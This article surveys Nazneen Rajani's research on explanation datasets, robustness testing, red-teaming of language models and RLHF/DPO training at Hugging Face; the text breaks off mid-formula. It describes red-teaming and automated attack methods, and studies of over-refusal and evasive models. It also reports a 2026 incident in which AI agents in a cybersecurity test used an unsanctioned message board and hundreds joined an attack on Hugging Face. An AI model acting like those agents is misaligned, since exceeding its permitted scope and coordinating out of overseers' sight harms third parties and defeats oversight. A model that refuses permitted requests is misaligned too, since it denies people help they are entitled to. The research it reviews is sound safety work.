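# Nazneen Rajani on red-teaming and RLHF for open language models

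## Her career and early work on testing language models

Nazneen Fatema Rajani is a computer scientist who works on testing language models and on training them to behave as their users want. In 2023, when the first wave of open chat models appeared, she was a research lead at Hugging Face, whose website, the Hub, lets developers publish AI models for anyone to download. While there, she wrote a post with colleagues on red-teaming, which means probing a model with prompts to find harmful or unwanted behaviour, and helped build Zephyr, an open chat model. Her company, Collinear AI, builds automated judges and stress tests for other firms' models.

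The work matters to open models because whoever downloads one still has to find out whether it is fit for use. Rajani said in Innovators Under 35's *Nazneen Rajani* (2024) that before she founded Collinear, there was "no clear evaluation for checking whether a model was ready to launch". Nearly all of her research is collaborative, so most of the findings below are the work of teams.

Rajani completed her PhD under Raymond Mooney at the University of Texas at Austin in August 2018. Her dissertation, *Explainable Improved Ensembling for Natural Language and Vision* (2018), presented a method for combining several models' answers based on where each model had found its answer as well as whether the models agreed. She then joined Salesforce Research, had moved to Hugging Face by mid-2022, and left in 2023 to found Collinear AI. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed her to a new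 advisory body on artificial intelligence. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists her among 39 members as Lead Researcher at Hugging Face, while its *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* gives her later title, founder and CEO of Collinear AI. The body's reports are collective, so they are poor evidence of any one member's views.

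### How a base model becomes a chat model

A language model starts out as a base model. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The base model can then continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to help anyone. If it receives the question "How do I get wine out of a carpet?", it may well continue with more household questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

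Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with most of this. Developers collect example prompts paired with good answers and continue training the model on those pairs, so it learns to imitate the answers. SFT requires someone to have written a good answer, and it can't use the information that one acceptable answer is better than another.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses exactly that information. It begins with preference data: the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person (or another model) marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, to score answers in line with those choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

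$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

What remains is to optimise the chat model against the reward model. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the chat model's parameters towards answers that score well. Most developers maximise the average score minus a penalty:

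$$\text{average } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance from the SFT model}$$

The distance measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have drifted from those of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement, reliable on answers like those in its training data. A chat model trained hard enough to raise its reward score will produce odd answers that score highly but that no person would choose.

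An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. With a closed model, outsiders can only send prompts and get answers, while the owner can watch for misuse, change the model overnight or cut a customer off. People who have the parameters can repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later, examine its internal workings, or fine-tune it for a language or trade that its makers ignored. They can also fine-tune away its refusals, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. A developer can release the parameters but keep training data, such as example answers and preference data, private. Published instructions also help outsiders, and Rajani co-wrote StackLLaMA with six others, a Hugging Face guide to training Meta's LLaMA model with RLHF.

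### Explanations as training data

Rajani had done a small version of this exercise at Salesforce in 2019, when she and her colleagues paid people to write text, fine-tuned a model on it, and found out how much the noise in the text hurt its performance. They used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test by Alon Talmor and colleagues whose questions depend on knowledge that most people have but seldom write down. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model would answer such questions better if it first produced an explanation.

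They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a question, its answer choices and the correct answer, highlighted the words in the question that justified that answer, and wrote a short explanation. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices were "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The worker wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The team called the collection Common Sense Explanations, or CoS-E. The web form blocked workers who highlighted nothing or wrote fewer than four words, and the researchers later sent back formulaic entries such as "X is the only option that is correct". Only one worker explained each question, so there was no second explanation to compare.

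In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned GPT, OpenAI's early text generator, to produce the worker's explanation from the question and the answer choices, followed by the words "commonsense says". The input did not indicate which answer was correct. In the second stage, this model wrote an explanation for every question, and the researchers attached each explanation to its question before passing both to BERT, a Google model they had adapted to pick among answer choices. They called this two-stage method Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations (CAGE).

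CommonsenseQA changed during the work, from three choices per question in version 1.0 to five in version 1.11. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | v1.0, validation set | v1.0, test set | v1.11, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without explanations | 63.8 | – | 56.7 |
| GPT alone, best earlier result | – | 54.8 | – |
| BERT, human explanations in training only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 58.2 |
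| BERT, generated explanations in training and testing (CAGE) | 72.6 | 64.7 | 55.7 |
| People | – | 95.3 | – |

The reported gain of 10 points is the difference between 64.7% and 54.8%, and part of it may come from replacing GPT with BERT as the model that picks the answer. The validation results allow a cleaner comparison because the same model picks the answers throughout. There, the generated explanations added 8.8 points. On version 1.11, which is harder and has five choices per question, CAGE scored a point below plain BERT. Rajani and her colleagues found nothing obviously wrong with the explanations CAGE wrote for this version. Many contained the right answer, but BERT failed to use it. Using human explanations in training gave a smaller gain than generated ones on version 1.0, but still helped on version 1.11.

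Another check showed that BERT did take the explanations into account. When the researchers replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% baseline. This is good evidence that the explanations influenced the final choice, but no evidence that they described how the model had reasoned. In *WT5?!* (2020), Narang and colleagues trained a much larger model to explain its own predictions, and conceded that it too might make up a plausible explanation that didn't reveal the real cause of its answer.

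Narang and colleagues also found some of the human explanations in CoS-E nonsensical. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, quotes one of their examples, in which the question is what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer", and the explanation is "health complications". Some workers had evidently pasted in stock phrases. According to the review's counts for version 1.11, "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears 529 times, "health complications" 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" 522 times. Version 1.11 has just under 11,000 explained questions, so if the counts cover all of them, these three phrases make up about 11% of the explanations.

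The most careful audit came from Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. One of them read all 1,221 explanations in the validation part of CoS-E version 1.11 and sorted them by whether they added background knowledge and whether they gave the answer away. Of these, 88.45% added no background knowledge. About half of that group only named the answer, and the other half did neither. Crowd workers who judged 120 questions found useful background in 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations, a higher share than the expert found but still poor.

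The workers found useful background in 85.8% of the explanations for the same 120 questions in ECQA, a replacement dataset that Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2021. An ECQA explanation covers why the right choice is right and why each of the others is wrong. For example, one question is about what you wait alongside in a reception area, and the answer is "people". The CoS-E explanation just combines the question and answer into one sentence. The ECQA explanation adds that nobody waits along with a motel, a chair or a hospital.

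Sun and colleagues also reinterpreted a 2019 test in which Rajani and colleagues had asked people to guess the answer from the explanation alone. The original test measured whether the explanation was sufficient by itself; people recovered the human answer 52% of the time from CoS-E, and the model's answer 42% of the time from generated text. Rajani's dissertation had tested visual explanations in a similar way, by uncovering parts of an image until people could answer a question about it. Sun and colleagues ran nearly the same test but treated a correct guess as leakage. A leaked answer does little harm to a human reader, but a model in training can copy it from the explanation and learn nothing about the world. ECQA leaks more than CoS-E, 83.3% against 43.3% by the workers' judgement, so the better explanations need more care when used as training data.

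The 2019 data still had value for its original purpose. Rajani and colleagues had acknowledged that many explanations stayed noisy after their checks, and claimed only that they were good enough to train a model on. After controlling for leakage, Sun and colleagues still measured large gains from adding explanations to 5% of the training examples, with both CoS-E and ECQA. But CoS-E still has a poor reputation for helping people understand an answer. *ACORN* (2024), a study of how to rate explanations, calls it widely used and "notoriously uninformative to humans".

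### Robustness Gym

CAGE looked like a clear advance with three answer choices, but not with five. Average accuracy on one test set gives little warning of such a reversal. Rajani's next large project, which she conceived with Karan Goel of Stanford, was about finding weaknesses before users do. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) presented a software toolkit for measuring robustness, meaning how well a model's performance holds up when inputs or users change in ways that should not matter.

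Researchers already had plenty of such tests, but each tool covered only some of them. Goel and colleagues sorted the tests into four kinds and illustrated them with film reviews that a model has to label as positive or negative. A subpopulation is a subset of the existing data on which the model may do badly, such as reviews under 50 words. A transformation changes the text in a way that has a known effect on the correct label. Replacing words with synonyms, for example, should leave the label the same. In an adversarial attack, the tester searches for any change to the text that makes the model fail, such as adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review. An evaluation set is a separate set of examples, borrowed or written for the purpose, such as new reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist. Robustness Gym represented all four in the same form, as "slices" of test examples, so that a user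 could run them together, save them as a suite, and print the results as a one-page report.

The researchers tried it on Salesforce's own commercial system for judging sentiment, in a three-hour video call with a member of the team that had built it. They could only send the system text and read its predictions, and they did all the computing on an ordinary laptop. The product team's main worry was bias against identity groups. Performance held up on nine identity-related words but dropped by as much as 18% on certain topics. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered performance by 6%, and it was 5% lower on a public dataset from elsewhere. The session covered 172 subpopulations, and performance fell significantly on 12 of them.

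The 18% is the worst result among 172 groups, a few of which would score badly by chance, so it should not be read as the size of a typical weakness. The more useful result is probably that the weakness was in topics rather than in identity words, which the team had already studied. The evidence that the toolkit was easy to use is much weaker, because it consists of one user's enthusiastic questionnaire, and a Robustness Gym author operated the software throughout.

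A second experiment covered systems that link names in a text to the right Wikipedia entry. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln," such a system has to tell the car maker from the city in Nebraska. On a standard dataset, Microsoft's commercial service scored 66.0% on sentences where all the names were capitalized and 35.7% where none were. (The score, F1, combines how many links were correct with how many the system found.) Google's score fell from 54.1% to 38.2%. A crude rule that always picked the most popular candidate beat every commercial service in the comparison by 1.7 points. An overall average would have shown that the services were mediocre, but not that they relied on popularity and capital letters.

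Goel and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows how to choose the right tests. They advised starting with coarse slices and moving to finer ones, keeping old tests to catch regressions, and avoiding attacks when computing power is short. The toolkit also relies on a correct answer, or at least a reference answer, to score against. Such answers are fairly easy to get for sentiment but difficult to get for longer generated text. The next tool Rajani worked on showed how badly misleading reference answers can be.

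### Tools for people outside the lab

*SummVis* (Vig, Kryściński, Goel and Rajani, 2021) introduced a viewer for checking automatic summaries against their source articles. It showed the two texts side by side, marked matching phrases, let users click through to the matching passage, and highlighted in red any name in the summary that the article never mentioned. In one worked example, three of four models had invented people's names. The human-written reference summary also contained a name missing from the article, and models may learn to invent names from such references. BERTScore, a popular automatic measure of similarity to the reference, gave the invented "David" a higher similarity (0.28) than the accurate word "man" (0.21 at best). Another invented name for the same article scored below zero, so this single example shows only that BERTScore can score an invented name above an accurate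 word.

Reporting test results was a separate problem. Goel and colleagues collected the model cards, short standard descriptions of what a model is for and how well it works, of all 3,301 models on Hugging Face's site in September 2020, and found evaluation results for 6.0% of the models. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard, Rajani and a fourth researcher tested an interactive version. Analysts could type in a sentence, see the model's prediction and disagree with it, upload a dataset, or define a group of examples and check the model's performance on it. The card warned them if the group was too small for a reliable result. Of 20 analysts without formal machine-learning training, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the ordinary one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information. These opinions came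 from hour-long interviews, and the study did not measure whether the analysts went on to make better decisions.

At Hugging Face, Rajani and 18 others wrote *Evaluate &amp; Evaluation on the Hub* (von Werra, Tunstall et al., 2022), which describes two linked tools that addressed the same concern. Evaluate was a free code library that let programmers score a model, check whether the difference between two models was statistically significant, or inspect a dataset for duplicates and skewed labels. Its implementations were shared and versioned, and came with notes on their limits. Evaluation on the Hub let people do much of this without programming. They chose a model, a dataset and a metric on a web page, and Hugging Face ran the test for free. At launch it covered more than 75,000 models and 11,000 datasets. The results went to the model's owner as a proposed addition to the model card. The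 owner could decline to display a bad score, but the proposal was public by default, so anyone could still read it.

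## The 2023 post on red-teaming language models

Evaluation on the Hub needed a dataset and a metric to run a test, but chatbots were failing in ways that no dataset covered. On 24 February 2023, Rajani and two Hugging Face colleagues, Nathan Lambert and Lewis Tunstall, published a short post called *Red-Teaming Large Language Models*, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT* reprints in full. As examples of poor testing, they cited Microsoft's Tay, which users goaded into racist tweets in 2016, and its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. They defined red-teaming, argued for doing more of it, summarised earlier findings and listed five pieces of work they wanted others to join, but ran no experiments for the post.

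### The argument

Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall define red-teaming as evaluation that "elicits model vulnerabilities that might lead to undesirable behaviors". They treat "jailbreaking", which means getting a model past its guardrails, as another term for red-teaming. Developers generally use the results to train the model to produce harmful text less often. The idea goes back to war games in which one side plays the enemy.

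The post separates red-teaming from tests such as adding "aaaabbbb" to a film review, which Robustness Gym had counted as an adversarial attack. Both try to fool the model, but a red-teaming prompt reads like ordinary language, so a real user could run into the same failure. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adds that natural questions can uncover systematic ways a model does harm, whereas attacks with odd strings usually look arbitrary. Researchers have not kept to this distinction. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 104 papers, includes work on strings found by computer search and added to the end of a prompt.

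Red-teaming takes a lot of work because the tester has to imagine how a model might fail, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. An easier way to prevent harm is to put a classifier in front of the model. If the classifier predicts that a prompt's topic could lead to an offensive answer, the user gets a canned reply. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall object that such a model would be "frequently evasive". For example, if a pharmacist asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, the classifier might block the question as one about poisoning, although the model could have answered it safely. This objection is strongest against filters that check only the prompt. A filter that also checks the model's draft answer could allow the answer to the pharmacist, but it would need more computing and make some mistakes of its own.

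The example reflects a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and it gets the best possible result if a red team counts only harmful answers.

For more serious dangers, the post recommends simulating situations in which a model seeks power or resources, persuades people to hurt themselves or others, or acts on the physical world, for instance by ordering chemicals online. It calls those with physical consequences "critical threat scenarios". Nobody explicitly trains a model to do these things, so its developers don't know in advance whether it can. The post concludes that they can find out only by simulating every scenario that could end badly, and that a model's safety therefore depends on the quality of the red-teaming.

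Read literally, that is too strong. Weak testing limits what developers know about a model's behaviour and deprives them of examples for further training, but it doesn't make the behaviour itself worse. Nor can anyone simulate every scenario. Perez and colleagues are more careful, saying that if no test question produces a harmful answer, that is evidence of low risk on the kind of questions tested.

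Finally, the post calls for companies, universities and governments to pool datasets and methods through a structured process, so that smaller organisations can also test before release. If safety depends on good red-teaming and good red-teaming is expensive, small developers will otherwise release models that they have barely tested. The post suggests starting with three public datasets, from Meta, Anthropic and the Allen Institute for AI. Ganguli and colleagues, who built the Anthropic dataset, put the cost of crowdworkers alone at $60,000 or more, and estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

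### The studies behind its findings

That dataset comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which is also the source of most of the six findings the post lists. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks on four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), without knowing which model they were talking to.

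| Model type | Safety measure | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None; one example conversation sets the format | 5,152 |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with helpful, honest and harmless answers | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 answers, and a reward model picks the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| RLHF | Training to score well with the reward model | 7,871 |

The prompted model has so many attacks because the workers' choices between its answers supplied the preference data for the reward model.

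The example conversations in the prompt made no noticeable difference to the workers' own ratings. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that the examples helped. Rejection sampling produced the models hardest to attack, but the researchers had the impression that these models were often harmless because they were evasive. They did not measure how often this happened.

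The best-known result, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, depends on the measure used. The reward model scored every answer for harmlessness, and on the worst score in each conversation, larger RLHF models did clearly better. The workers also rated their own success, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall conflate the two measures when they write that attack success shows no trend with size "except RLHF models". The reward model's scores are also somewhat circular evidence, since RLHF had trained these models to raise them. The trend did hold after a statistical check for differences in the workers' skill and in how harmful their aims were. It is reasonable evidence that RLHF did what it was designed to do, but weaker evidence that a determined person would find the larger model harder to break.

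People also disagreed about what had worked. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated each attack's success on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which allows for the agreement that guessing would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ganguli and colleagues got 0.32 among the original worker and the three reviewers. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the original worker raised it to 0.55. Some of the disagreement may have come from the workers' lack of knowledge, since the researchers did not know whether workers could tell working instructions for a weapon from nonsense.

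The post is also less precise than its source when it reports higher success rates for non-violent categories of harm. In the study, lying, cheating and similar "non violent unethical behavior" had a relatively high success rate among the five most common categories. But the researchers also noted that requests for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language.

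Paying people by the task also affected the data. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some of them repeatedly filled in a template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. Automated attacks can be repetitive too. Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. It flagged 18,444, or 3.7%. When they used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. The researchers presented their method as a complement to manual testing and said it would not find every failure.

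### What became of the five requests

The post's first request was for an open dataset of attacks on code generation. Ganguli and colleagues had seen no such attacks in their data, although their models' training data included Python code. This gap closed fairly quickly. In December 2023, Meta released CyberSecEval, an open set of tests for whether models write insecure code or agree to help with cyberattacks. The survey by Feffer and colleagues also covers studies in which researchers got models to write vulnerable code or phishing material.

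The second request was for ways to red-team critical threat scenarios. Large developers now run simulations of such scenarios, and in July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards and had meant to keep them off the internet. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board during the test, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises more isolated test environments, without which such simulations can cause the damage they are meant to predict.

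The record on sharing, the third request, is mixed. Researchers reuse one another's material. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 53 borrowed an existing list of risks. Rajani later published Collinear's CatAttack dataset on Hugging Face. Companies have been less forthcoming about tests of their own products. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most by companies. Three led to the publication of specific harmful examples, and only one led to the publication of a full dataset, Anthropic's from 2022. Complete costs were not disclosed for any of the six, so a small developer could not use these exercises to draw up a budget.

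Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that if they released their data, others could use it to train a deliberately harmful model, and that it might expose weaknesses in systems already in use. They decided that the benefits of release were greater, but regretted having to decide alone, with no neutral forum in which to discuss it.

The last two requests concern evasiveness. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall wanted researchers to measure the trade-off between evasiveness and helpfulness and to map its Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both counts. Part of this work has been done. Feffer and colleagues cite a benchmark by Röttger and colleagues for "exaggerated safety", on which models refused to explain how to buy a can of coke. But red-teamers seldom report both safety and helpfulness. In the review by Wan and colleagues, 66 of the 76 papers gave an attack success rate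 and only three measured utility. The review covers papers from six academic sources up to June 2025, so practice inside companies may be better. In published research, though, a model can still look safe because it refuses too much, as Anthropic's rejection-sampling models may have in 2022.

### How much assurance red-teaming gives

Feffer and colleagues doubt that red-teaming, as usually described, can assure anyone that a model is safe. The six exercises they examined differed in purpose, participants, the time testers had and what the organisers disclosed. All found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the problems, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had. In a post on what makes a dialog agent useful, published shortly before the red-teaming post, Rajani and co-authors had asked how to record the effects of red-teaming.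 Feffer and colleagues say that using red-teaming as an answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater".

Feffer and colleagues see some value in red-teaming, which in every case turned up behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they argue that nobody can interpret a result without knowing what the testers were looking for, and this criticism also applies to the 2023 post. The post uses one term both for getting a chatbot to be rude and for finding out whether a model would order dangerous chemicals, and it doesn't indicate when a developer has tested enough. Feffer and colleagues list questions to settle before testing, such as which version of the model is being tested, what threat the exercise covers, how much risk is acceptable and who has to fix any problems it finds.

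A red-teaming exercise also needs someone to decide which attacks succeeded. Wan and colleagues studied this step by applying eight common automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under one type of attack. One researcher also labelled every answer by hand and judged that the attack had succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's, no real difference. A classifier from the HarmBench project gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look more dangerous.

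The HarmBench classifier missed many of the answers that contained fake news or fake reviews. The HarmBench gap was also small enough to be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human labeller had passed, and 32 of those appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human labeller counted as successful. The labels come from one person, so they are only a point of reference. The evaluator that matched them most closely was a language model given written criteria for harm and asked for a yes-or-no decision.

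This result is awkward for the small developers Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall had in mind. Shared prompts save them the work of inventing attacks, but two teams could run the same prompts on the same two models and recommend different ones. Wan and colleagues advise checking the evaluator against a small hand-labelled sample and using more than one evaluator when comparing models.

Microsoft's red team took a similarly modest view of red-teaming in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which distinguishes the practice from safety benchmarking and concludes that the work of securing AI systems is never complete. Red-teaming is further limited for open-weight models, because tests before release cannot cover how other people later modify the model.

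## Aligning open chat models at Hugging Face

A month before the red-teaming post, Rajani, Nathan Lambert, Victor Sanh and Thomas Wolf surveyed how companies were turning language models into chatbots. Hugging Face's *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023) compares five systems: Google's LaMDA, Meta's BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's Sparrow, Anthropic's Assistant and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which stands in for ChatGPT because OpenAI had not documented ChatGPT. Only BlenderBot 3 was open. All but LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 used RLHF. InstructGPT was fine-tuned on about 12,700 examples, Assistant on 150,000 or more, and BlenderBot 3 on 20 datasets of between 18,000 and 1.2 million examples.

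The post draws three lessons from the comparison. First, teaching a model to follow instructions takes very little data compared with the original training. The post estimates a few hundred examples, though the figures in its own table are far higher. Second, fine-tuning on good human-written answers makes a model safer and more helpful. Third, fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning helps with problems that need several steps and makes the model less evasive on sensitive topics. The post's first open question is how much reinforcement learning matters, and whether developers could match RLHF just by fine-tuning on better examples.

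Much of Rajani's other work at Hugging Face relates to that question. She belonged to the H4 team, short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", which aimed to reproduce OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe in the open, starting from base models that others had trained. The StackLLaMA guide was an early product of this effort.

### Half a million dollars of human data

Rajani described the project in *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*, a recorded guest lecture for Stanford's CS25 on 31 October 2023. H4 spent about half a million dollars on data from the vendors Surge and Scale AI. It bought roughly 10,000 prompts with human-written answers for SFT, and 20,000 dialogues in which an annotator chose the better of two model answers at each turn. The annotators talked to H4's current model for a week, then the team fine-tuned it on the results and gave them the new version the next week.

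When Rajani read the preference ratings from a pilot study, she disagreed with most of them. She then had her own team rate about 100 examples, and its members barely agreed with one another. She thought H4's models were so poor in early 2023 that raters were choosing arbitrarily between two bad answers. The models' poor quality also influenced H4's instructions to annotators. OpenAI's published instructions put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, but H4 put helpfulness first and left harmlessness out because it wanted a reasonably capable model before it worked on safety.

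H4 fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the human-written answers and compared it with models fine-tuned on much smaller sets, including the 1,000 examples Meta had collected for a model called LIMA. H4's model did slightly better on most standard multiple-choice tests but worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. After about 4,000 examples, more data brought almost no gain on MT-Bench. So a few thousand good examples seem to provide most of the benefit of SFT, but these results don't show whether SFT can match RLHF. The lecture includes no results for a model trained on the 20,000 preference dialogues.

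H4 also released No Robots, a public set of 10,000 human-written examples with Rajani as first author. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* warns that models trained on it may score lower on MT-Bench than models trained on synthetic data, because GPT-4 tends to prefer models that learned from OpenAI's GPT models. The team had seen signs of this preference in one of its own experiments. The card recommends also submitting models to Chatbot Arena, where people vote.

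### GPT-4 against human raters

By 2023, developers routinely claimed that people preferred their new model to ChatGPT some percentage of the time, when GPT-4 had actually made the judgments. Rajani, Lambert, Tunstall and four others tested whether GPT-4 could replace human judges in Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* (2023). They collected 327 prompts, 25 of them about code, and had four open models answer each. Annotators from Scale AI compared the answers in pairs for helpfulness and truthfulness, on a scale from 1 (the first answer was much better) to 8 (the second was much better). GPT-4 made the same comparisons on the same scale, in random order.

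The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Only the differences between ratings matter. In a further run, GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with answers by skilled people.

| Answers from | Scale AI annotators | GPT-4 | GPT-4, human-written answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 1140 | 1134 | 1148 |
| Koala 13B | 1073 | 1082 | 1097 |
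| OpenAssistant 12B | 986 | 972 | 985 |
| People | – | – | 940 |
| Dolly 12B | 802 | 812 | 824 |

An Elo difference translates into an expected win rate by a formula of the same shape as the one for reward models, with 10 in place of $e$ and the difference divided by 400. For Vicuna against Koala, as the annotators rated them, it gives

$$P(\text{Vicuna wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(1140-1073)/400}} \approx 0.60$$

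GPT-4 put the four models in the same order as the annotators, with similar gaps. It was an adequate substitute for the annotators in roughly ranking models this far apart. The order of the top two is uncertain in both columns because the error ranges overlap.

The rating of 940 for the human-written answers is stranger, because it implies that GPT-4 would choose Vicuna's answer over a person's about 77% of the time. Rajani and her co-authors suspected that GPT-4 favours the style of models trained on the output of other large models, and compared this to doping. In one of their examples, the question was the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. The person wrote "Fiction". Koala wrote a paragraph that described Fermina Daza, the woman at the centre of the novel, as one of two men in love with "her". GPT-4 gave Koala's answer the strongest possible preference and called it more accurate.

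The experiment can't show how much of this preference is for familiar style and how much is for length. Half of the human-written answers were 42 tokens (words or word fragments) or shorter. Many users might also prefer a paragraph to the single word "Fiction", at least if they hadn't read the book. OpenAssistant was trained on conversations written by human volunteers, yet it was also rated above the human answers, though within the margin of error. The annotators never rated the human-written answers, so nobody knows whether they would have ranked those answers first.

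GPT-4 also had a clear position bias. It gave far too many 1s, meaning it favoured whichever answer came first. Random ordering stops this from helping any particular model, but each single judgement becomes less reliable. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt that described the bias and asked GPT-4 to correct for it. GPT-4 overcorrected and favoured the second answer, though less strongly, and Koala and OpenAssistant moved ahead of Vicuna. Asking for a separate score for each answer worked better. Hugging Face reported that this reduced the bias substantially, while Rajani said in her lecture that it helped "a little bit".

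GPT-4 and the annotators agreed only moderately on individual answers. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.55 for creative writing, 0.46 for commonsense reasoning, 0.44 for question answering, 0.40 for summarization and 0.33 for code. The researchers took the low figures on factual tasks as a sign that people are better than GPT-4 at noticing errors. That is plausible, but the study doesn't report how well two human annotators agreed with each other, which we would need to know to judge how low these correlations are. Given how little H4's own members agreed in the pilot, a correlation of 0.5 may not be far below what two people would achieve.

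### How Zephyr learned from GPT-4's scores

In October 2023, H4 released a model trained without human annotation. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Zephyr*, on which Rajani is fourth author. They started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model with 7 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, and trained it in two stages on text and ratings from OpenAI's models. Training a model on another model's output is called distillation.

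The first stage was SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. After the first attempt, the model made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out unhelpful answers and kept about 200,000 conversations.

The second stage used UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had rated on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The answers came from a pool of 17 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*. For each prompt, H4 took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one, because always taking the worst answer would have made the two answers too easy to tell apart.

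H4 trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford had published in May 2023. DPO rests on the fact that the last step of RLHF, raising the reward score without drifting too far from the SFT model, has a known best solution. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal chat model for a reward $r$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after SFT, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

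Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that a model writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the same drift penalty as in RLHF. $Z(x)$ is a quantity that nobody can compute in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. The formula for preferences uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains involves only probabilities that the two language models can supply. The loss that training tries to reduce, for a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, is

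$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

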